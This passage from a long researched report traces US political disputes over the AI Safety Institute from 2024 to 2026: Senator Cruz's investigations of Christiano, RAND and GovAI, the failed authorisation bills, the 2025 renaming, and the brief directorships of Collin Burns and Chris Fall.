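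The continuity also has less flattering explanations. The center inherited the institute's agreements, methods and some of its staff, and continuing existing tests is easier than designing new ones. The companies were already testing their models for biological and cyber risks and had their own reasons to want help. An administration that disliked talk of "safety" could describe the same work as national security without changing much of it.

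Christiano's role makes it especially hard to use the center as a comparison. He was the institute's technical lead and remained in that role after the administration changed and the institute was renamed. Because he was the main figure in the dispute, the similar agendas cannot show what the institute would have done without him.

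## How Senate Republicans used the ties against the institute in 2024

While the institute was writing its first guidance and negotiating access to companies' models, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was investigating the people and donors around it. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. Between July and November 2024, he wrote to RAND, the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and three other agencies, and the committee's Republicans wrote a memo about Christiano. Republicans were in the minority, so Cruz could not issue subpoenas on his own and depended on the recipients to cooperate.

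He accused wealthy funders and large AI companies of writing rules that would shut out their rivals, the Biden administration of using AI safety as a cover for censorship, and foreign organisations of shaping American policy. Effective altruism had a small part in the first two accusations and none in the third.

### How the conservative press told the story

In April, The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, had already combined the accusations about rules and censorship. Its article *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, published about a week after Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, called him "a leader of 'Effective Altruism'" and treated his job as part of a "broader infiltration" of federal agencies and politicians' offices.

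The article said that Bankman-Fried had popularised the movement, and it repeated Fudzilla's mistake of reporting Christiano's even odds of "doom" as even odds of human extinction. It also accused Moskovitz of "direct pay for play" because he had met Biden after spending more than $50 million to get him elected. The meeting shows that Moskovitz had access to the president, but the article offered no evidence that he had asked for anyone's appointment.

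The author quoted a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy to show what effective altruists wanted. The bill would have let a new federal agency declare an emergency, seize the weights of advanced models and halt their development. The author admitted the bill was unlikely to pass, but argued that groups funded by Open Philanthropy were trying to get the same result by placing people like Christiano in the administration. The institute had no power over companies, so Christiano could not have done any of this from there.

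The article connected this to censorship less directly. The author claimed that effective altruists held together "a coalition of leftist issues groups" inside the administration, and blamed Biden's order for the politics of Gemini, Google's AI model, because Google had referred to the order in a paper. Google published the paper before Christiano joined the institute. Google's reference to the order is also poor evidence that effective altruists influenced how it trained Gemini.

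Effective altruism is the only thing in this story that connects Moskovitz's money, Christiano's forecasts and Google's chatbot. Cruz made similar accusations over the following months but rarely mentioned the movement.

### The July letter about borrowed staff

Cruz wrote to Raimondo on 1 July about the people doing AI work in her department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation. Biden's order had told agencies to take more than 100 actions, and in April the White House announced that they had completed everything due within 180 days. Cruz pointed out that they had hired only 150 people for AI roles and asked who had done the work. He suggested that the agencies had borrowed people through IPA assignments, which let an outside organisation keep paying the salary.

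Agencies could have paused other projects or given existing employees more work, a more mundane explanation that Cruz mentioned himself. He evidently considered it possible, since he asked the department about staff who had taken on extra AI work or moved to it full-time. His office was less careful in the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, which stated that agencies had completed "all required actions" by April. That was incorrect, because NIST's 270-day tasks were not due until late July.

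Cruz's evidence about who was paying came from press reports, including Politico's 2022 reporting on Eric Schmidt and the White House science office. A March 2024 New York Post article was his source for the claim that Moskovitz, "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement", was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. The letter does not otherwise mention effective altruism. Cruz did not name any fellow at the Commerce Department or say which office one worked in, so the claim does not show that Moskovitz's money paid for anyone at the institute.

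Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, which the press release shortened to "Big Tech". The fellows probably came from Horizon, in which case a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy paid them. Cruz had described a charity's grants as corporate salaries. Moskovitz had left Facebook in 2008, and Cruz's argument would have been stronger if he had mentioned Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

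He was right that the system of borrowing staff was hard to inspect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, had seen advantages in the system but told Congress in 2022 that the government's personnel office did not know how often agencies used it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The Commerce Department was also asking Congress to fund 33 more full-time positions at NIST for AI research, standards and testing, so a senator could reasonably want to know how many people already did such work before funding more.

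Cruz asked for the name, title, office and duties of everyone on loan to the department, with copies of their agreements, and gave Raimondo until 15 July. He complained that the department had not responded to earlier inquiries from his staff. It is not clear whether Raimondo answered, and Cruz did not cite any answer in his letters to RAND and the Justice Department later that year. Axios noted that the inquiry could become a long one if Republicans won the Senate in November, which they did.

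Christiano appeared only in a footnote, as an example of officials who were "closely tied" to the dominant companies and might see their confidential data. Cruz called him the head of the institute, but he was its head of AI safety. Cruz also cited the weaker of Christiano's company ties, a job at OpenAI that had ended three years earlier, and left out his trusteeship at Anthropic, which had ended less than three months earlier.

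### The memo on Christiano and the resignation claim

On 11 July Breitbart, a right-wing news site, published the committee Republicans' memo about Christiano. According to Breitbart's account of it, NIST employees had threatened to resign over his appointment. The claim had become more definite since it first appeared:

1. In early March, VentureBeat attributed it to "at least two sources", both anonymous, and described the appointment as something that staff expected.
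2. A week later, The Daily Beast repeated it as "a mutiny brewing", without any new sources.
3. In July, Breitbart's account of the memo presented the threats as plain fact.

Nobody had to invent anything for this to happen. The March article did report threats to resign, and the people who described them may have been telling the truth. But its readers could see that the claim depended on two unnamed people and wonder how many employees they were speaking about, while the July version gave readers no reason to wonder. Citing the memo also makes the claim seem to have a congressional source, although it came from two people who spoke to one reporter.

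The claim had become easier to check by then, because Christiano had been in the job for three months. Senate staff could have asked NIST whether anyone had left or complained in writing. Ten days before Breitbart published the memo, Cruz sent Raimondo a letter with four detailed questions about AI staff, including what percentage of their time they spent on AI. He did not ask about resignations or how the department had chosen Christiano. His staff may not yet have taken an interest in the story when they drafted the questions, or they may have already considered it settled.

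In July, the claim became an argument against NIST's AI programme. The employees in VentureBeat's account had threatened to resign because they feared for NIST's objectivity. Cruz, however, objected to much of the work itself, because he thought Biden's order would discourage innovation and protect established companies.

### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are meant to restrain it. Cruz made this argument most fully in late July, when the committee considered several AI bills, including one to authorise the institute. His opening remarks are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. As he described it, capture takes place in stages:

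1. Wealthy AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies exaggerate how dangerous their products are.
2. Their companies place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write frameworks and bills.
3. The companies applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from competition.

Cruz did not mention effective altruism in these remarks. The theory does not depend on it, and the movement's role makes the first stage less plausible. Cruz assumed that the warnings were a sales pitch, since the dangers were "all theoretical". But many effective altruists had been warning about AI for years before there was an AI industry to protect, so they were probably sincere. Christiano does not fit the second stage well either. He had worked for OpenAI, but there is no evidence that the company placed him in government.

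Sincere people can still help an industry capture its regulator. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. On this view, the question is whether the rules Christiano and Open Philanthropy favoured would help companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic against smaller rivals, regardless of whether either believed in the danger.

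The institute could do little to help them directly, because its guidance was voluntary. In his letter to Raimondo, Cruz relied instead on the order's compulsory reporting rules, for which she was responsible as Secretary of Commerce. These rules required developers of the most powerful models and owners of large computing clusters to give the government information. They initially covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only the richest companies could afford that much computing, so a typical start-up would have had no model to report. This supports Open Philanthropy's reply that such rules burden the leading companies most.

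But a later secretary could have lowered the threshold, and SIIA had pointed out that states were starting to write NIST's guidance into law. The institute's first draft guidance on misuse also recommended precautions that developers of open models might be unable to take. If a state had required those precautions, companies that keep their models private, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have had an advantage.

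This is better evidence for Cruz's argument than anything he cited in the letter to Raimondo, though he could not have used it then because the institute had not yet published the draft. But it is evidence about the draft's effects and doesn't show who wanted them. When open-model developers complained, the institute changed its advice in their favour, which a captured agency would have had little reason to do.

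### RAND and the censorship argument

By September Cruz was writing mainly about censorship. He sent a letter to Matheny at RAND on the 13th, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. Throughout the letter he called Vice President Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, the "AI Czar", and he wrote that leaders of the organisations and companies he discussed were funding her campaign.

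In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz argued that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked and now wanted similar control over AI. RAND had helped with the first effort, in his view, and then helped write section 4 of the executive order. That section required NIST to develop safety standards and developers to report safety test results. Cruz concluded that the government could use the standards to decide "what content Americans can see and share".

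Cruz's opening quotation, about "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", came from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case about the administration's dealings with social media companies. He attributed the dissent to Justice Clarence Thomas in a footnote, but Justice Samuel Alito wrote it. That June, the majority had ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so the court did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

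He had better evidence about RAND's research interests. He cited its Homeland Security contracts on misinformation and a 2023 RAND report on virtual worlds that discussed tracking false information there. In April 2024 two RAND researchers suggested in a paper on generative AI and misinformation that the government could set requirements for "basic content moderation regimes", such as filters on what people ask a model and what it answers. They also warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order, and recommended that Congress consider more permanent measures.

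The April paper is the most relevant of these because it proposed government rules on what AI systems may produce. People who care about free speech had good reason to object to it. However, RAND published it almost six months after Biden signed the order, and its proposals were advice that policymakers could ignore. Cruz did not show that RAND had asked any company to remove a post, or that the institute had adopted the paper's proposals.

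NIST's own publications gave Cruz a little more support. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 was partly meant to help developers limit misinformation and hate speech, as he pointed out in November. Harris had also used "safety" very broadly. Speaking about AI's existential threats at the British summit in 2023, she called misinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy. If officials use the same word for biological weapons and false news stories, it is reasonable to ask how much their safety standards will cover. But the profile was voluntary, and the order required companies to report test results, not to pass the tests.

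The ties to effective altruism are evidence against the censorship argument. The movement's critics had complained that its focus on catastrophe drew attention away from bias and misinformation. If effective altruists had controlled NIST's AI work, NIST would probably have focused less on the subjects that Cruz thought would lead to censorship. An opponent could accuse the institute of either obsessing over extinction or policing speech, but the same group is unlikely to have been behind both.

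Cruz mentioned effective altruism only once in the letter. He described Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND and former OpenAI director, as an "effective altruism advocate", and listed her among RAND's connections to the established AI companies. She was an odd choice because she was one of the directors who had removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and she left the board when he returned. In May 2024 she publicly warned against letting AI companies govern themselves, as one of Cruz's footnotes indicates. She favoured regulation, which Cruz opposed, but people at OpenAI would probably not have seen her as its representative.

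Cruz made a more serious mistake when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy mainly gave away Moskovitz and Tuna's money, not the companies'. The mistake made the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND for AI work look like a payment from companies that RAND's proposals might affect. Without that mistake, Cruz would have had to argue that Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic influenced the grants, which is possible, but he offered no evidence for it.

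He could also easily have avoided the outdated description of Matheny as an Anthropic trustee, because the Anthropic announcement he cited was almost a year old and said that trustees serve one-year terms.

Cruz set a deadline of 27 September and invited whistleblowers to contact his office. He had five requests, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) summarises. In addition to the list of federal grants and contracts, he wanted:

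- a detailed explanation of RAND's part in drafting the order;
- the names of staff who had worked on it, had come from the federal government since Biden signed it, or had received pay from another organisation for their work at RAND since January 2021;
- a list of meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023;
- all documents and research that RAND had given the federal government since January 2021.

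The list of meetings and RAND's drafts could have shown how much of section 4 came from RAND. The request for all research was much less practical, because most of RAND's work is for the government and he allowed two weeks. It is unclear what, if anything, RAND sent him.

### The foreign-influence argument

Republicans won the presidency and the Senate in November. On November 21, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Oxford nonprofit whose research the institute had cited. He accused GovAI of breaking the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to register with the Justice Department. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the letter in early December.

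Cruz had evidence of political activity in the United States, which he needed to show that the act applied. GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies and taken part in a Senate forum on AI, and its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. He took some of this evidence from GovAI's annual report. GovAI was also about to host a conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute on how companies should manage the risks of advanced models.

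Cruz also had to show that somebody was doing this work for a foreign principal, the act's term for the foreign government, party, organisation or person behind an agent. His letter is confusing on this point, because he called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent", meaning the organisation giving the orders, but concluded that GovAI itself should register, which is the agent's duty. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), took him to mean that GovAI's American branch was the agent and that foreigners directed it.

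That reading makes legal sense, but Cruz himself dismissed the branch as a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, and a shell cannot do much lobbying. He would have had to identify the people who did the lobbying and show that the British organisation directed them. If he meant that the British government was the principal, he needed more evidence than a joint conference and some "research collaborations", since two organisations can work together without either controlling the other.

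Cruz also wrote that none of the act's exemptions applied, but he discussed only the one for academic and scientific work. He said GovAI lost that exemption by advocating policies, and cited Justice Department advice from 2023 in support. Other exemptions include one for some people who register as ordinary lobbyists. Cruz had not established that GovAI had to register, though that does not mean he was wrong to ask.

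His claim that GovAI influenced the institute was weaker. He noted that GovAI belonged to the consortium and that the institute had cited it in the misuse guidance, but RAND, METR and OpenAI also belonged to the consortium, and the institute had cited them too. He misnamed the guidance and described it as a future "regulatory framework", although it was voluntary. He also wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because its website mentioned unemployment and inequality. None of the three GovAI works cited in the guidance was about either subject.

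Cruz used GovAI as an example in a broader complaint about Europe. In April 2024, the Biden administration had agreed to work with Britain on testing AI models, and in September it had signed an international AI treaty. Cruz objected that Congress had not told the administration to do either, and that the administration had not given Congress the British agreement or asked the Senate to ratify the treaty. These are fair complaints about the separation of powers, but they do not show that Britain was regulating American companies, as he alleged. He called the UK AI Safety Institute an "AI regulator", but it was a research and testing body with no regulatory power.

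The two governments had announced their cooperation publicly, and officials working together do not have to register as foreign agents. American companies had reason to welcome the cooperation, because joint tests could save them from repeating the same work in two countries. Still, someone who thought British policy too cautious could reasonably worry that shared methods would bring in British assumptions about risk.

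Cruz did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy in the letter, although Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI. Foreign control was probably the more useful accusation, because voters understand it and a law requires people to disclose it. No law requires an organisation to disclose that its staff or donors are effective altruists.

He asked the Justice Department to provide, by 12 December, any record of GovAI's registration, the department's correspondence with GovAI since January 2023, and its communications with GovAI or other "foreign counterparts" under a departmental AI programme. A spokesperson told FedScoop (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*) that GovAI was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. Neither the Justice Department nor NIST immediately commented.

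In 2025, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz also used consortium membership against an American nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he questioned the group's federal grants and its support for state AI laws. He listed its membership as part of its work for Biden's "AI 'safety' agenda", and claimed that the consortium, which also included Apple and Bank of America, really aimed to help the administration build rules for policing speech. He did not mention effective altruism.

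## What the ties cost the institute in law, money and name

The institute lost nothing as a direct result of Cruz's letters or the memo on Christiano. But over the next two years, a bill to make it permanent failed, its director left, the Commerce Department renamed it, and its budget stayed at about $10 million. The ties to effective altruism are one of several possible causes of these setbacks.

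### The Senate bill

In 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would have given the institute the legal basis it lacked while keeping its standards voluntary.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Its sponsors included Young and two other Republicans on the committee, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. All three senators were still sponsors on the day of the vote, less than three weeks after Breitbart published the committee Republicans' memo on Christiano.

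OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported. Cruz could take this as a sign of regulatory capture, but Meta published the weights of its main models at the time, and rules that favoured closed models would have hurt it. Axios (2024) reported that the institute also had support from small technology companies, which had little reason to help OpenAI shut them out.

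Cruz filed dozens of amendments. The most drastic would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order, his administration's "AI Bill of Rights" (a non-binding statement of principles) and anything similar. No other senator supported that amendment, according to Axios (2024).

He had more success with an amendment on AI ethics, which the committee adopted. It would have required the White House to forbid federal agencies from advising that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", or that developers should assess whether their systems harm some groups more than others. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described what was apparently the same amendment as a ban on guidance saying that one race or sex is superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist.

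This amendment would have left alone the tests for hacking and biological weapons, which were Christiano's responsibility, so it was a strange choice if Cruz's main worry was effective altruism.

Cruz came closest to objecting to the institute's staff when he told the committee that the bill would make permanent a "radical" institute "run by White House political officials and members of big tech". He was presumably referring to Kelly, whom Raimondo had hired from the White House, and Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. But his complaint was about their former employers, and he could have made it even if neither had any link to effective altruism.

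### The House bill

Six weeks later the House Science Committee approved its own version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Six members of the committee had written to NIST in December 2023 about the planned research awards, so if the early disputes had turned legislators against the institute, the effect should have been visible here.

Three of the six signatories instead sponsored the bill. Obernolte led it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Lucas and Lofgren co-sponsored it, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). A fourth signatory, Stevens, complained that it included too little money for the institute.

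Nobody mentioned effective altruism, RAND or Christiano in the debate on the bill, according to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024). Lofgren repeated the scientific complaint from the 2023 letter, saying that the science behind AI safety was "in its infancy", but this time she gave it as a reason to support the institute's work.

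The members disagreed mainly about money. The bill authorised $10 million a year, and Lofgren pointed out that Britain was giving its institute ten times as much. Lucas thought $10 million was "more than enough" for now, and said it was twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work that year.

Lofgren was also "disappointed" that the bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. She accepted that the mission would stay the same, but expected the new name to cause needless confusion at home and abroad. A bill with sponsors from both parties was already proposing to drop "safety" from the institute's name two months before Trump won the election.

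The bill's supporters came from both sides of the argument about which dangers deserve attention first. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy, and also from Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that Rumman Chowdhury had run.

### Why neither bill passed

Supporters hoped to attach the legislation to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. After the November election Obernolte was still "very optimistic", and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had just added his name to the Senate version, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter to Congress in October asking it to write the institute's work into law by the end of the year.

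Congressional leaders released the text of the defense bill on 7 December with few AI provisions and none for the institute (Axios, 2024). A few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, had held out against adding it. Cruz said he saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. His party was also about to take over the Senate and the White House, so it had little reason to accept a bill negotiated under Democratic control.

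Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, blamed a more general Republican reluctance, telling NOTUS that Republicans never wanted to support anything that "might spend money" or that someone could portray as regulation. His description is partisan, and Young, Blackburn, Wicker and Rounds are exceptions, but it fits the hold-outs reasonably well.

No legislator appears to have given effective altruism as a reason for opposing either bill. Young said that nobody had "offered a substantive objection" to his bill, and that he was happy to "call it something else". A new name might have won over a senator who disliked the institute's association with Biden, but it would not have reassured one who distrusted its staff.

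The ties could still have mattered in private. Cruz had spent months gathering material on Christiano, Moskovitz and RAND, which may have made him more determined to block the bill. But he also objected to several other AI bills, and he was not alone. At the July meeting, seven senators voted against a bill that had nothing to do with the institute's staff and would have given academic researchers access to computing power.

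### The departures and layoffs of early 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised the previous July. The platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. MeriTalk and NOTUS had both wrongly reported that the order created the institute. Anyone who believed this would have seen the institute as part of what Trump had promised to undo.

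NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Kelly announced her departure in early February. She had come to the institute from Biden's White House, so the change of president is enough to explain why she left.

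The institute then seemed likely to lose most of its staff. On 19 February Axios reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs and that the institute was being "gutted". Agencies can dismiss new federal employees more easily during probation, which typically lasts a year, and most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Meyer put the number at risk across NIST at up to 500 of roughly 3,400 employees.

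The actual dismissals were much smaller. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department fired 73 probationary employees at NIST on 3 March. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handled federal subsidies for semiconductor factories. According to Axios (2025), none of the 73 were technical staff, so the institute's testers kept their jobs in that round, though the institute may have lost some administrators. The semiconductor programme, which lost the most staff, had no part in the dispute over effective altruism.

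Christiano stayed too, and moved to an advisory role only after the renaming in June. He is now also the executive director of ARC. He arrived in April 2024, so if he was serving the usual year of probation, the administration could easily have dismissed him in March 2025. Officials who wanted to remove effective altruists from the institute would surely have started with him.

### Lutnick's reasons for the new name

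At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Lutnick praised NIST scientists' understanding of AI and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach based on standards, like the one the agency had used for cybersecurity.

Lutnick announced the institute's new name on 3 June 2025. He gave his reason in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025): "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators.

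This complaint was odd because the institute's guidance was voluntary, but it resembles the censorship argument in Cruz's letter to RAND. Lutnick did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or Christiano.

In its announcement, the department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" seems to exclude the loss of human control, which might reflect distrust of people who worry about an AI takeover. The department could also have chosen the word for unrelated reasons, since the institute's own draft guidance on misuse had left out loss of control too, and the House members had complained about speculative research without mentioning the movement.

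The center's other new tasks included examining foreign rivals' AI systems for hidden backdoors, tracking international competition, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) described the new name as a sign of the administration's shift from AI safety towards rapid growth.

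Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Meyer, the government said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation. Neither Cruz nor Lutnick had any say in that decision, which suggests that "safety" was losing its appeal for reasons well beyond Christiano's appointment.

### Four explanations compared

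The setbacks of 2024 and 2025 have four plausible explanations, which lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | Opponents of the bill cite the ties; Christiano is among the first to go | Cruz complained of White House and company influence; Christiano stayed |
| Origin under Biden | Opponents attack Biden's order; the body becomes acceptable once Trump's officials adopt it | Cruz called such bills an extension of Biden's approach; Lutnick kept the body under a new name |
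| General budget cuts | Recent hires across NIST lose their jobs, whatever their subject | More than half of those dismissed worked in the semiconductor offices |
| Change of AI policy | The government drops the word "safety" and turns to security and competition | Lutnick did both in June 2025, four months after Britain's change of name |

Budget cuts explain the layoffs well, but not the new name, which saved no money. The institute's origin under Biden best explains why the Senate bill failed, since Cruz gave that reason. That origin cannot fully explain Lutnick's actions, because he could have closed the institute but chose to keep it. The change in AI policy better explains the new name and tasks.

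Effective altruism could have contributed indirectly to that change of policy. Some Republicans may have distrusted warnings about AI partly because they associated them with Bankman-Fried and with rich donors such as Moskovitz. They might then have said that they objected to regulation, a position that is easier to defend in public. Their public statements cannot rule this out.

But such an effect would have come more from the movement's reputation than from anyone's job at the institute. People who associated the word "safety" with effective altruists would probably still have done so if Raimondo had hired someone else to run the tests. A critic would need evidence that someone withdrew support for the institute because of the appointment to show that the appointment itself did the damage. Young, Blackburn and Wicker did not withdraw theirs, and Rounds added his support seven months after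 Raimondo announced the appointment.

### The budget and the bills of 2026

Congress gave the institute its first $10 million in March 2024, as VentureBeat was reporting the staff's objections to Christiano. The center received up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and ABC News gave the same annual figure that November. This was about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. The ties therefore led to no visible cut. They might have prevented an increase, but when the House committee discussed one in September 2024, Lucas objected only to the cost.

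Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill in February 2026, this time to authorise the center. The bill also provided for prize competitions, wider access to federal data and a coalition with allies on AI standards. Cruz, whose opposition had helped stop the first version, was by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee.

The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's new bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the level in his 2024 bill, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

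Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million, ten times the center's budget, and separately proposed lifting a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said in his opening statement that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, though he did not want the issue to hold up the bill. Three years earlier, in 2023, Obernolte had signed the letter questioning how NIST would spend the institute's money.

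The House Science Committee also adopted an amendment by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, directing the center to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, according to its records. The Republican-led committee approved the amendment by voice vote, although critics could have seen the institute's 2024 tests on a similar subject as a sign of Christiano's influence.

The June vote is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that Republicans could accept the body once it was no longer Biden's, because the same House committee had approved a similar bill in 2024, while he was president. The resistance that year came from the Senate, so a vote on Young and Cantwell's bill in Cruz's committee would be a better test.

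Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much larger draft that would write the center into law and override many state AI laws. Combining the two provisions could win support from companies and Republicans who want a single national policy. It could also reduce support for the center among legislators who want to keep their states' rules.

Lofgren said after the June meeting that she hoped the full House would take up the committee's bills before the end of the Congress, according to her office. Bills left unfinished when the Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Obernolte's bill would name the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It had evidently not become law by 8 November 2026, because the government was still calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

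## Past associations as a bar to leading the center in 2026

Christiano kept a post at the institute after a new president took office and the institute was renamed. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a researcher with a similar background, lost the top job at the center within days, reportedly because of where he had worked.

### Collin Burns's removal

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. The Commerce Department picked him to direct the center, but by 23 April it had instead chosen Chris Fall, a science administrator from Trump's first term. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House had stepped in to remove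 him four days into his tenure, which people attributed partly to its antipathy towards Anthropic.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder account in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. She wrote that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Fall. A Commerce official told her that the department had decided to move in a different direction and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

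The two versions may describe the same few days, since new employees often spend their first week on paperwork and briefings. They differ more on who made the decision. If the Post is right, the White House overruled a choice the Commerce Department had already made. The department almost certainly knew about Burns's job at Anthropic, because he listed it on his LinkedIn profile. The White House's surprise therefore suggests that nobody had properly consulted it.

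Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon effectively blacklisted it in February, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. The government still used Anthropic's products. Mitchell cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

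None of these accounts mentions effective altruism. Anthropic had early ties to the movement, but working there does not make someone an effective altruist. The Pentagon's dispute with the company was about how the military could use its models. Someone in the White House may privately have equated Anthropic with the movement, but the reported objection was to employment at Anthropic.

Burns's job at Anthropic raised a real ethics problem. He had only just left, so he would probably have had to stay out of matters involving the company for a year, and any shares he still owned would have been a further conflict. The accounts contain no information on whether anyone considered having him recuse himself or sell any shares, and no objection to his earlier job at OpenAI, whose models the center also tests. The focus on Anthropic is consistent with a political grievance against the company, but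 also with ordinary ethics practice, because he had left OpenAI more than a year before.

### Burns and Christiano compared

The two cases look alike, because in both of them people objected to a safety researcher's past. They differ on almost everything else:

| | Christiano, 2024 | Burns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | NIST employees, according to VentureBeat's anonymous sources | The White House, according to the Washington Post |
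| To what | His association with effective altruism and longtermism, and a rushed hire | His work at Anthropic |
| On what evidence | His funders and past posts were on record; his beliefs were mostly other people's descriptions | His job was on record; the department confirmed changing its mind but gave no reason |
| With what result | Raimondo appointed him, and he stayed | He lost the job after about four days |

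The result depended on who objected. Raimondo could ignore threats to leave from NIST's scientists, but the Commerce Department could hardly keep a director the White House wanted out.

The objection to Burns had a firmer factual basis than the one to Christiano, since anyone could check that Burns had worked at Anthropic. But the scientists' reported objection to Christiano was more relevant to the work, because they feared his beliefs would bias his tests. The White House reportedly objected to Burns because he was connected to a company it was fighting, and there are no reports that it worried he would test models badly.

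Christiano was still working for the center in April 2026, although he had been an Anthropic trustee and his nonprofit had taken money from Open Philanthropy. This also makes it unlikely that the administration had a general rule against people with such ties. His tie to Anthropic had ended two years earlier, and he was not running the center, which may be why no objections to him were reported.

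### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had no such history. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit. MeriTalk's summary of his career lists no AI company.

He resigned after about three months. When the Commerce Department confirmed this on 20 July, an official told Axios that the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary. It had not said so in April, when it announced him as the center's next director and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason for his departure.

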